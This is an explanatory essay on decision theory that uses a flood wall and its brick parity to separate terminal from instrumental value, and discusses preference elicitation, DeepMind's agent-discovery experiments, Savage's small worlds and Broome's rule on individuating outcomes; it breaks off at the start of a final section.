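# How an agent should choose which features of the world to track, and whether it values them for themselves or for their use

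## Why a wall's height matters and its brick parity does not

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Its problems usually come with the possible states and options already listed. Outside the textbook, someone has to decide which features of the world to include. A farmer walking past a wall could attend to its height, its colour, the age of the mortar, the number of bricks or the moss on the north face, but has time for perhaps two of these. The choice depends on what the farmer values and on how the rest of the world depends on the wall. People easily confuse these two factors, because a thing can matter a great deal to someone who does not value it for itself.

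Philosophers have long distinguished terminal from instrumental value. Something has *terminal value* for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, apart from what it leads to or indicates (in ethics this is more often called intrinsic value). It has *instrumental value* if it helps bring about something else the agent values. Both kinds of value can apply to *features*, which are properties of the world that can vary, such as a wall's height or colour.

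### The wall, the flood and the field

A brick wall stands between a river and a field. It has either eleven or twelve courses (horizontal rows of bricks), and the owner does not remember which. When the river floods, the water rises above the top of the eleventh course but stays below the top of the twelfth, so the wall keeps the water out only if it has at least twelve courses. The owner cares about the field and can still add a course before the flood, using some bricks and a day's work.

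The wall also has a *brick parity*, which is whether it contains an odd or even number of bricks. Parity is useless to the owner, but only because of how the builders worked. They laid the bricks irregularly, with half-bricks at the corners and assorted pieces in the gaps, so an odd total is as likely in a low wall as in a high one. If they had put exactly 41 bricks in every course, eleven courses would come to 451 and twelve to 492, and the owner could tell from an odd total that the wall was low.

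The contrast between a wall's rough height and its brick parity comes from reader comments on johnswentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The flood, the field and the careless builders are invented additions.

An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out. Leaving aside the cost of the bricks, two outcomes are enough for the owner: the field stays dry, or the field floods. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the owner's gives 1 to the dry field and 0 to the flooded one. Nothing prevents longer descriptions, such as "field dry, wall high, bricks odd". The owner's function would give 1 to every description that has a dry field in it, whatever it adds about the wall, and in that sense neither height nor parity has any terminal value here. (A real farmer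 presumably wants the field for the crop and the crop for food or money. The example stops the chain at the field by decree.)

A *partition* divides possible states into groups, and the agent ignores differences within each group. Height and parity together allow four states of the wall: low and odd, low and even, high and odd, high and even. The owner can merge these into two groups, low walls and high walls, and still predict what the flood will do just as well. Sorting by parity also makes two groups, and if all four states are equally likely, learning the parity removes exactly as much uncertainty about the wall as learning the height. But each parity group mixes walls that hold with walls that do not, so learning the parity would tell the owner nothing more about the field.

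### Utilities belong to outcomes, expected utilities to actions

The owner chooses an action, such as laying a course, and the outcome follows with some probability. The action's *expected utility* measures its value based on the value of its possible outcomes. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a page from the website Utilitarianism.net, calculates this by assigning each possible outcome a probability and a real number for how good it is, multiplying the two, and adding the products.

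Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, based his account of means and ends on this difference between outcomes and actions. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), he complained that English uses one verb for both. A man may want to save his sister's life and want to give her penicillin, but the word "want" does not show that the drug is a means. The wall's owner likewise wants both a dry field and a high wall.

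Yudkowsky's first attempt to repair this in words was to call a thing instrumental if its desirability depends on its expected consequences, and terminal if it does not. He then broke the definition himself. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would not give her the penicillin. So the desirability of saving her does depend on consequences after all, and by the verbal definition her life was only ever a means to something. That is plainly the wrong answer, and he gave up on English and wrote down a small decision system with four parts:

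- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, do not give it;
- a utility function from outcomes to numbers: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which takes each action to a set of probabilities for the outcomes: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3.

The expected utility of an action *a* is then

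$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the outcomes. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and the system picks the action with the highest score.

The utility function now represents terminal value, which resolves the puzzle about the black hole. In this system outcomes do not lead to further outcomes, so "the sister recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with one very low utility. Her recovery can still count in its favour as a term in the utility function, but the destruction of the Earth counts against it far more heavily. An agent may refuse to bring about something it values if the consequences are bad enough, and this is no evidence that it values the thing only as a means.

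The difference between utility and expected utility also explains why a familiar argument fails. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that a mother cares only about her own happiness and helps her son for the sake of that. Told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky compares this to a type error in programming, where one kind of object is supplied in a place that needs another. The philosopher's first claim is about which outcomes the mother values, but the second is about which action had the highest expected utility for her. Every agent of this kind picks the action with the highest expected utility, so the second claim is true of all of them and doesn't show which outcomes any of them values. Likewise, if an owner spends a whole day raising the wall, we can infer that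 raising it had a high expected utility, but not whether the owner values tall walls for their own sake.

Yudkowsky points out that the four-part system contains no instrumental value, because actions lead straight to outcomes with nothing in between. In that system, the owner's problem would consist of the action "lay a course", the outcome "the field stays dry" and a probability joining them. The wall's height would not appear. It enters only when the agent works out where the probabilities come from, which requires a model of how one event leads to another. If some state B tends to produce C however B came about, an agent that wants C can first look for a way to get B. Here B is a high wall and C is a dry field. On Yudkowsky's account, instrumental value is a planning shortcut that such regularities make possible.

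The wall's height has instrumental value only as long as a higher wall keeps out more water. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a driver who needs to get into a car but doesn't do it by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. An owner who reached twelve courses by pulling bricks out of the base would have a high wall with a hole in it, and should consider whether it stops water instead of counting courses. Instrumental value also changes with beliefs about facts, while the utility function stays the same. If the owner comes to believe that the flood rises through the soil behind the wall, height loses its value, though the owner's goal hasn't changed. Yudkowsky thought that people who miss this badly misread each other. Two people who agree that crime is bad may each think the other is evil because one expects a gun ban to lower crime and the other expects it to raise crime.

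The short LessWrong entry *terminal vs instrumental* warns that adding up the instrumental values of all the events in a chain can count the same good several times, because an event's instrumental value depends on what comes after it. If the owner adds up the value of the mortar, the twelfth course and the dry field, crediting each with the same harvest, the owner counts that harvest three times. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people use "utility function" both for an agent's ultimate values and for its preferences among particular actions or states. In the looser sense, the owner has a utility function that favours high walls. The argument about tracking needs the sense defined above, in which the owner's utility function does not favour high walls.

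The formal version is simple partly because it assumes things that are hard to get in practice. It assumes that the agent's utility function is already written down, but Yudkowsky admits that people cannot print theirs out, and finding out what belongs in it takes separate tests. It also assumes that the agent has a complete list of outcomes and can think about them without using any time or computation. Such an agent could track every feature of the wall, whereas an agent with limited time and computation has to choose which ones to track.

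### Three things that "tracking" runs together

Saying that the owner "tracks" the height of the wall could mean three things. It could mean that height is part of the owner's utility function, so that of two outcomes alike in everything else, the owner would prefer the one with the taller wall. It could mean that height is part of the owner's model of the world, as one of the things the owner uses to predict what will happen to the field. Or it could mean that the owner puts effort into measuring the height, by going out with a ladder and counting the rows of bricks.

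The owner of this wall doesn't value its height for itself, but the owner's model uses the height to predict whether the field will flood. Whether the owner has reason to measure the height depends on the situation. An owner who will add another course anyway, because bricks are cheap and a flood would be ruinous, may know that the field depends on the height and still have no reason to measure it. People can also put effort into tracking a feature that they neither value nor use for prediction. A bookkeeper might record the number of bricks every spring because the ledger has a column for it, though nobody prefers one number to another or forecasts anything from it.

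Yudkowsky's four parts help to distinguish these. The utility function represents the agent's values, and the conditional probability function represents its predictions. Observation has no part of its own, so it has to be represented as an action. Yudkowsky allows a single action to stand for a sequence of acts, and by a small extension one such action could be "count the courses, and lay another if there are eleven". The agent then compares looking with its other actions by expected utility, and may not choose to look.

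An agent *tracks* a feature when it spends effort observing the feature and keeps a representation of it when choosing what to do. A feature has *instrumental relevance* if it is a cause or a sign of other things the agent values.

### Four cases

Suppose the field passes to a new owner who wants it dry, as the old owner did, but also likes the wall to have an even number of bricks. She likes this for its own sake. Her utility function gives a slightly higher number to an outcome where the count is even than to the same outcome where it is odd. The builders left her one spare brick, which she can mortar on top. Adding it would change the parity but would not hold back any water.

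She has a reason to count, because she should add the brick if the total is odd but not if it is even. Adding it without counting doesn't help, since if odd and even were equally likely before, they are equally likely afterwards.

Then the wall becomes a protected monument, and nobody may add or remove a brick. She would still prefer it to have an even number of bricks. But whether the number is odd or even, she will do the same things tomorrow that she would have done without counting.

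| Feature, and for whom | Valued for itself? | Bears on something else the person values? | Can a choice turn on it? | Worth observing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, for the first owner | No | Yes, a low wall lets the flood in | Yes, lay a course or leave the wall | Yes, if checking is cheap enough |
| Parity, for the first owner | No | No | No | No |
| Parity, for the new owner with a spare brick | Yes | No | Yes, add the brick or keep it | Yes, if counting is cheap enough |
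| Parity, for the new owner when nobody may alter the wall | Yes | No | No | No |

Valuing a feature for itself is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make it worth observing. The first owner should check the wall's height even though that owner doesn't value it for itself. The new owner values the brick parity of her protected wall for itself but has no reason to count the bricks.

The new owner may also want to know the count, but that is different from wanting the number of bricks to be even. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in discussing the mother and her son. An agent can steer towards a future in which the son is alive, or towards one in which the agent believes that he is alive, and these are different aims even though an agent pursuing either has to think about the son. If the owner values knowing the count, then her knowing it is part of the outcome and she has a reason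 to count the bricks in the protected wall, but she gains nothing by counting if all she values is that the number be even. A person kept awake by uncertainty also has a reason to count, because she values sleep.

Instrumental relevance is not enough to make a feature worth measuring either. If the river is already at the foot of the wall, and the owner has no bricks, no sandbags and nothing in the field to carry away, the wall's height will determine the outcome, but the owner can't act on a measurement of it. In both of the cases where looking is worthwhile, the person has at least two actions open and the better one depends on the feature. How much looking is worth can then be calculated, and the result can change even if the person's values and the wall stay the same. For example, if a neighbour offers the new owner a wall with a certified even number of bricks in exchange for her protected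 one, she has a reason to count the bricks in hers.

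## Finding out whether a feature is valued for its own sake

We were given the wall owner's utility function, but we don't have one for real people. The obvious way to start finding out whether farmers like high walls for their own sake is to ask them.

### Asking why until the answers stop

When asked why the wall's height matters, the owner says that a low wall would let the flood into the field. When asked why that matters, the owner has no further reason and simply wants a dry field. Height is therefore a means, and the dry field is an end. This owner doesn't care whether the number of bricks is even or odd, so there is nothing to ask about parity. The new owner likes an even number of bricks and can give no further reason for it, so for that owner parity is an end.

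The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) puts the same questions to someone who thinks it good to help people in need. The person answers that helping is good because it satisfies people's needs, that satisfying their needs is good because it pleases them, and that perhaps it "just is" good that people are pleased. The entry argues that the questions must end somewhere, because if one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, something must have goodness that it didn't get from anything else.

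Decision analysts use this as a working method. Ralph Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* that people should work out their values before listing their options, since options are only means to those values. He separates *fundamental objectives*, which a person cares about for themselves in a given decision, from *means objectives*. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Asset Management* applies the distinction to a pipeline. Reducing accidents is a means to saving lives, avoiding environmental damage, and keeping the pipeline running, which brings in revenue. Only the fundamental objectives should go into the final scoring of options, to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

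According to the blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), Clemen and Reilly suggest four questions for this sorting. One is "Why is that important?" Another asks which more general objective this one is an aspect of, and it catches a mistake that "why" alone can produce. Suppose the owner wants the north end of the field dry "because then the whole field is dry". A dry north end is part of what the owner wants and doesn't cause the rest of the field to be dry, but the owner's answer makes it look like a means.

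Asking why has other weaknesses. It only works on features somebody thought to mention, and people forget a lot. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that individuals often miss up to half of the objectives they later call important. People can also stop giving reasons because they are tired or embarrassed. An answer doesn't rule out a second reason either. Someone who says an even wall fetches a better price may also like even walls.

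The chain can also loop. An owner might want a high wall to keep the field dry, a dry field to grow a crop, a crop to earn money, and money to buy bricks for the wall. The owner may want each thing for the reason given, and nothing in the loop for its own sake. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley would have accepted this, because he denied that something must be valuable in itself for other things to be valuable as means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes his view, John Dewey had earlier argued that an end in one context is a means in another.

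But an agent with a utility function cannot agree with Beardsley entirely. Suppose the function gives different numbers to two outcomes. If we change the features of the first outcome one at a time until it becomes the second, the number has to change at some step. The outcomes just before and after that step differ in a single feature, so the agent values that feature for itself, at least given how everything else stands. If the owner in the loop prefers one outcome to another, then some feature ends the chain, whether or not the owner can name it. The argument requires every outcome along the way to be possible, which is not always true.

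### Changing one feature and nothing else

That argument also supplies a second test. Describe two outcomes that are alike in everything except the feature, and ask which one the person prefers. If *f* and *f′* are two values of the feature and *x* describes everything else, the feature has terminal value for the agent when

$$U(f, x) \neq U(f', x)$$

for at least one way of filling in *x*.

The test for height compares a dry field behind a wall of eleven courses with an equally dry field behind a wall of twelve. The first owner doesn't mind how high the wall is or whether the number of courses is even, but the new owner prefers the even wall. The test also shows when someone has a second reason for a preference. If the wall's price is the same in both outcomes and she still prefers the even one, she likes evenness as well as money.

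If an owner prefers one of two outcomes that differ only in a certain feature, she values that feature for its own sake, but indifference between one such pair doesn't rule this out. She may like an even number of bricks in a standing wall and not care how many are in a heap of rubble, so comparing two heaps would miss her preference. People also find it hard to imagine everything else staying the same. An owner asked to picture a low wall and a dry field may feel uneasy about the low wall because of next year's flood. The description has to say that the field stays dry next year and every year after.

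It is harder to tell whether someone values a feature for its own sake when that feature can't vary alone. For example, nobody can change whether a wall has an even number of bricks without changing the number of bricks. Someone who prefers a wall of 492 bricks to one of 493 might like even numbers or might like fewer bricks. If she also prefers 492 to 491, a simple taste for more or fewer bricks can't explain her preferences. Other features are more tightly tied together. A person who values being loved by someone in particular can't compare two outcomes that differ in whether that person loves her but not in anything that person thinks, feels or does.

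### Imagining the feature alone

In 1903, the British philosopher G. E. Moore advised testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would be good. Moore took goodness to be a property of the thing, not a fact about anyone's preferences, but his test is easily adapted to preferences. We can ask whether a person would want a universe to exist if it contained only that thing.

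A twelve-course wall with no river and no field would do nothing for the first owner. An even-numbered wall in an empty universe might still please the new owner. (Parity can't exist entirely alone, so she has to be allowed some bricks.)

Moore used the test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought hedonists must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. He found this absurd. Roderick Chisholm later tried to turn the test into a definition, on which a state is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness in the world. After Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee found faults in the details, he instead asked what attitude would be fitting towards a state contemplated without regard to its circumstances or consequences.

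Isolation is a severe test because it removes a thing's relations to other things along with its effects, and sometimes a person cares about those relations. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) gives the example of mementos, which connect people to someone they care about. People value this connection for its own sake, not as a way to get something else, but a memento of a dead friend would lose it in an otherwise empty universe.

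### Coats, pens and a wall that once held back a flood

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), Korsgaard argued that philosophers had conflated two contrasts. One is between final goods, which people value as ends, and instrumental goods, which they value as means. The other is between intrinsic goods, whose value comes from the things themselves, and extrinsic goods, whose value comes from their relations to other things. If these are separate contrasts, something can be a final good because of its relations, and Moore's test will wrongly reject it.

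Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one want it for more than warmth, since they won't swap it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better, and they may list it among their lifelong wishes, beside travel and peace of mind. Yet nobody would care about coats if humans didn't feel the cold.

In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) suggested that a thing's value as an end may even depend on its usefulness. His example was the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has served its purpose, but Kagan thought that the world might still be richer for having it, and that it would probably not have this value without its history as an instrument.

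In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker replies that these examples contradict what their own defenders mean by final value. On one common account, a thing has final value only if it doesn't get that value from the value of something else. Kagan says the pen has final value because of its instrumental value, but it had instrumental value because of the value of what it brought about. If "because" carries over from one step to the next, the pen's value comes from the value of something else, so it isn't final. Tucker makes the same argument with two other accounts of final value, one based on which attitudes are fitting and one based on direct contributions to the value of the world.

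The argument depends on what explains the pen's value. A defender of Kagan could say that the pen matters because of the historical fact of what it did, and not because what it did was good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a thing might have value in its own right because it is a means to something, whatever value that something has. Tucker would probably find this implausible for the best-known cases. He considers a dress that people treasure because Princess Diana owned it, an example from *A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. If Diana had been a villain, he argues, the dress would not have the same value, so its value must depend on the value of her life and not merely on who owned it. That seems right about the dress, but it is less clear that it holds for every relic, since collectors also pay for things that belonged to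 murderers.

Tucker thinks the pen, the dress and the coat have *sentimental value*, which he treats as neither final nor instrumental. A thing has sentimental value for a particular person because it can stir that person's feelings, whereas he takes final value to be impartial. Even if he is right, the pen may still belong in someone's utility function, because a utility function records what one agent prefers, and a person may prefer that the pen survive even if the universe is no better for it.

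Suppose the wall once held back a flood, but the river has since moved away and the owner still wants to keep the wall. Suppose also that an identical replica could replace it without the owner ever finding out. If the owner still prefers the outcome where the original stands, its history has terminal value for them. The isolation test would miss this, because in an empty universe there was no flood. If the owner has no preference as long as looking at the wall gives them the same warm feeling in both outcomes, the wall was a means to that feeling.

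### Cutting a feature off from its effects

All of these tests depend on what people say about imagined cases. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test based on behaviour under experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

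Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right is worth

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

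and going left is worth 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

The variables are the mouse's decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, the rule for how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the decision is the mouse's policy. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches the square it aims for only a quarter of the time, aiming left is worth 0.70, and a mouse that knows this will switch to aiming left. It will also switch if the ice stays as it was but the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten. The mouse responds to both changes, so position and cheese still look equally important to it.

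To separate them, we next feed the mouse at random, wherever it ends up, so that its position no longer affects whether it eats. If we then change the ice again, the mouse has no reason to adapt, because it only cared about its position as a way to get the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is no effect to remove, and the mouse does adapt when the cheese moves.

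Kenton and colleagues record this with a *terminal edge*, an arrow from the mechanism of one variable to the mechanism of another. There is a terminal edge from the cheese to the mouse's decision because two conditions hold:

- the mouse's policy still responds to changes in how the cheese is placed after the experimenter has removed any effects that getting the cheese has on other variables;
- the policy stops responding if the experimenter removes the effects of the decision itself, for example by making left and right lead to the same place.

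The second condition checks that the mouse adapts because of what its decision will bring about. A terminal edge runs from a variable that the agent values for itself to one of the agent's decisions. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure labels every variable correctly.

The wall's owner is deciding whether to lay another course. On firm ground, this makes the wall higher. On soft ground, the extra weight might make the wall sink by more than the height of a course, leaving it lower than before. In that case, an owner who knows about the ground will build on firm ground but not on soft ground. If a dam upstream then keeps the field dry however high the wall is, the owner no longer has a reason to treat firm and soft ground differently, so height has no terminal edge. The dry field does have one, because the owner's choice responds to what keeps the field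 dry.

The new owner must decide whether to add her spare brick, and she adds it only if the count is odd. A neighbour also pays her if the wall has an even number of bricks. We can separate parity from its effects by having the neighbour pay her whatever the count is. If she still chooses according to the count, she values evenness for itself, since someone who only wanted the payment would stop doing so.

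### What the experiment takes for granted

The test can't detect a value that no decision affects. Once the new owner's wall is a protected monument, the experiment finds no terminal edge from parity, although she still prefers an even count. Kenton and colleagues found a similar failure in an example with two agents, where one agent's decision doesn't lead directly to its own utility. Their procedure identifies neither that decision nor that utility.

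The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model contains the owner's decision and the wall's height but not the field, height has no effects to cut off. The owner responds to how the height comes about, so the test will indicate that the owner values height for itself. Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, which determines the thermometer, which determines whether the readings are correct. The designer values correct readings in a model with all three variables, but seems to value the thermometer if the modeller leaves out the readings.

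They accept this, and say that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables. The why-questions have the same limitation, because an end in one decision frame is a means in another, according to a chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*. In practice, a finding that someone values a feature for itself can be wrong if the list of the feature's possible uses leaves one out.

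The post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* objects that the test starts from convenient variables and does not say how to find them. Its example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which in the example makes heart disease more likely, and HDL, which makes it less likely. An experimenter can raise the total by raising either one, so raising the total has no single effect on the heart. The post adopts a standard from work by Rubenstein: a variable is suitable when every way of setting it to a given value has the same effects on whatever is being studied. By that standard, if some ways of raising the wall's height leave holes at the bottom, height is a poor variable and the number of sound courses would be a better one.

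Another of the five assumptions is that after every change the agent chooses what is best for it in the new situation, but real agents take time to learn. An owner who has built on firm ground and held back on soft ground for forty years may do the same in the first spring after the dam is finished. An experimenter who watched only that spring would conclude that the owner values height for itself. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by imagining that the situation repeats many times and that the experimenter measures behaviour once the agent has finished learning. That works for a mouse in a laboratory, but when people face a decision only once or twice in a lifetime, the experimenter has to guess what they would eventually have learned to do.

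The assumption also affects what counts as an agent. A thermostat behaves the same way after somebody replaces its heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent on this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. A comment under the forum post *Discovering Agents* argues that people present the opposite problem. A single event can change a person's whole policy, which makes it hard to separate the policy from the individual choice, as the method requires.

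### Why watching is not enough

Usually nobody can dam the river, and the only evidence is a record of what someone did. For example, a neighbour has watched the wall for thirty years. There was a flood every spring, and whenever the wall had dropped below twelve courses, the owner built it up again before the flood. The neighbour considers two utility functions the owner might have. One gives 1 to a dry field and 0 to a flooded one. The other ignores the field and gives 1 to a wall of at least twelve courses and 0 to a lower one.

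In all those years a wall of twelve courses kept the field dry and a lower one did not. So every action had the same expected utility under both functions, and an owner with either would have made the same choices. Another thirty years like these would not help the neighbour decide between them, but a year in which the field's dryness no longer depended on the wall's height might. If a dam made the wall unnecessary, an owner who cared only about the field would have no reason to keep building, while an owner who cared about height would carry on.

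Even then, the neighbour would need to know what the owner believed, because an owner who wants only a dry field and doesn't trust the dam will also keep laying bricks.

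## Deciding which differences between outcomes to count

The tests for terminal value may show that the wall's new owner likes an even number of bricks for its own sake. This preference can affect her choices only if the outcomes she compares differ in whether the number is even. If she lists only "field dry" and "field flooded" as outcomes, no utility function over that list can express the preference.

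The statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave decision theory one of its standard forms, required descriptions of the world to "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Mamou (2018), who quotes this requirement in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes it to cover everything about the consequences that the agent cares about. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, for example, the outcomes are usually sums of money, which assumes that the bettor gets no pleasure from the colours themselves.

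### What a coarse outcome hides

Suppose the new owner wants a higher wall, and two builders offer her plans. Both plans are certain to produce a high wall, which she values at 100 because it keeps the field dry. An even number of bricks is worth another 5 to her. The first builder counts as he works and will finish on an even number with probability 0.9. The second doesn't count, so for him the probability is 0.5. If the outcomes mention parity, the two plans are worth

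$$100 + 0.9 \times 5 = 104.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 + 0.5 \times 5 = 102.5$$

which is a difference of 2. If she describes the result of both plans as "a high wall", she has to give both the same number, and the difference disappears. Now let the first builder charge slightly more, by an amount that she values at 1. She will hire the second builder to save the money, and her expected utility will be 1 lower than it could have been.

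"A high wall" still means something as an outcome. It stands for an average over the finer outcomes that it covers. Mamou gives the rule from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If a proposition *p* can come true in several mutually exclusive ways *p*ᵢ, its desirability is

$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\, P(p_i \mid p)$$

Here a high wall is worth 105 if the number is even and 100 if it is odd. If she assumes a 0.7 chance of an even number, the average is 103.5, which is 1 too low for the first plan and 1 too high for the second. She could get both right by using a separate average for each plan, but then she would have to think about parity.

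The formula also shows that she can safely leave parity out if she doesn't care about it, because then the outcomes she averages are worth the same. She can also leave it out if she does care but every plan gives her the same chance of an even number for a wall of a given height. For example, if neither builder counts, both plans are worth 102.5, and she may as well hire the cheaper one. Mamou describes someone who likes to be warm while drawing balls from an urn, in a room whose temperature never changes. Adding the temperature to the outcomes would be harmless but couldn't affect the choice.

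### Small worlds

An agent can't include every difference between outcomes just to be safe. Twenty features with two values each give more than a million outcomes, and its owner would need a utility for each outcome and a probability of each outcome under every plan. The forum post *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* gives the example of someone deciding whether to hold a birthday party indoors, outdoors or on a covered porch when it might rain. It's unclear whether a single drop counts as rain, or whether "outdoors with the cake indoors" is a separate option. People somehow cut the possibilities down to six, three places in two kinds of weather, and the post calls this step "magic" because nobody can explain in detail how they do it.

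Savage knew that people leave things out when they make real decisions. He called the simplified version of a problem a *small world* and the full version the *grand world*. An outcome that people treat as settled in the small world is usually still a gamble in the grand world. The owner's "high wall", for example, is a gamble on parity, on how long the mortar lasts and on much else. Savage's theory gives good advice in the small world only if the number the owner attaches to the coarse outcome is a fair average over the more detailed outcomes it could turn out to be.

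Savage didn't think that this could always be arranged. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he said that you can always look before you leap in a small world, but that in a large one there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* notes that a company making cans can show that no other design uses less tin, but an aircraft maker can't foresee all the conditions in which a flight control system will have to work. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds, and complains that Savage's successors do so anyway.

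Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, emphasised that people construct their small worlds. He saw an expected utility calculation as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance and may or may not be convincing. The owner's figure of 104.5 treats the first builder as a weighted coin with known odds. If she knows only that he seems careful, the comparison is rough, and a difference of 2 may mean little.

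### Maurice's holidays

Leaving out a distinction can also make a sensible person look incoherent. The philosopher John Broome's example, which Mamou retells, is a man called Maurice who chooses between two holidays at a time. Offered Rome or home, he stays at home. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. If we write *A* ≻ *B* when he prefers *A* to *B*, then

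$$\text{home} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home}$$

These preferences violate *transitivity*, the requirement that anyone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. No utility function fits them, because the number for home would have to be higher than itself.

Maurice has an explanation. He is content to stay at home when the alternative is Rome, but when the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home makes him look like a coward. On his account there are two ways of staying at home, and his preferences run

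$$\text{home, refusing Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home, refusing mountaineering}$$

The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this. Maurice would make the same choices as before, and only the description of the outcomes has changed.

### If any difference can split an outcome

Maurice's explanation is believable, but the same method works for explanations that nobody should believe. Suppose a man chooses a brick wall over an earth bank, the bank over a hedge, and the hedge over a brick wall. He has no reason for this and hasn't noticed the cycle. By chance, the brick wall in his first choice had an even number of bricks and the one in his third choice had an odd number. If parity is allowed to split outcomes, we can write

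$$\text{even brick wall} \succ \text{bank} \succ \text{hedge} \succ \text{odd brick wall}$$

and he comes out consistent, although he never counted a brick.

In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) show how to redescribe any choices so that some preference ranking fits them. They pair each option with the set of options on offer at the time. Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes, such as "home, from a choice of home or Rome". Each outcome occurs in only one choice, so the choices can't conflict. Broome worries that transitivity then rules nothing out, which is what Mamou calls the emptiness problem.

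If agents could split outcomes at will, mistakes that psychologists have documented would also no longer count as mistakes. Mamou describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981) about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. People usually prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Yet they also prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to the certain death of 400. Both certain options leave 200 people alive, and both gambles have the same odds, so most theorists call these choices inconsistent. But this assumes that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome, which an agent free to split outcomes could deny.

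### Broome's rule

Broome used the problem against a view that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he described a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans add no further requirement, but moderate ones believe that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including cyclical ones. Broome argued that the moderate position fails because it relies on transitivity to rule out some patterns of choice, and transitivity can't do this unless something limits how finely people divide outcomes.

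Broome's proposed limit is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considered a version that allows any split but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless something makes it rational to prefer one. Both versions imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, which a Humean can't accept. Broome therefore concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

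For the new owner, the answer then depends on whether it is rational to prefer an even number of bricks. If it isn't, the first version treats the even high wall and the odd high wall as one outcome, so there is no difference of 2 between the builders' plans. Under the second version, she may list the walls separately but must give both the same value. Under either version, she would then be making a mistake by paying the first builder extra.

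This seems to ask too much of rationality, as the philosopher James Dreier argued and Mamou agrees. The agent's liking for even numbers is harmless and fits with everything else she wants, and it is hard to say what she has got wrong. The rule also requires us to know which differences justify a preference before we can check anyone's choices for consistency, and philosophers disagree about which ones do. Broome replies that the alternative is worse, because without some such rule nobody is ever inconsistent.

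A defender could also make the rule less strict by appealing to her enjoyment. If she enjoys knowing that her wall is even, the outcomes differ in her enjoyment, which almost everyone accepts as a good reason for a preference. But this doesn't cover the case in which the wall is a protected monument and she never learns the count. She still prefers it to be even, and Broome's rule would count that difference only if the evenness itself were a good reason for her preference.

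### Asking what the chooser cares about

Unlike the man who chose the hedge, the new owner cares about parity. Humeans can use this difference to limit splitting without judging whether her preference is reasonable.

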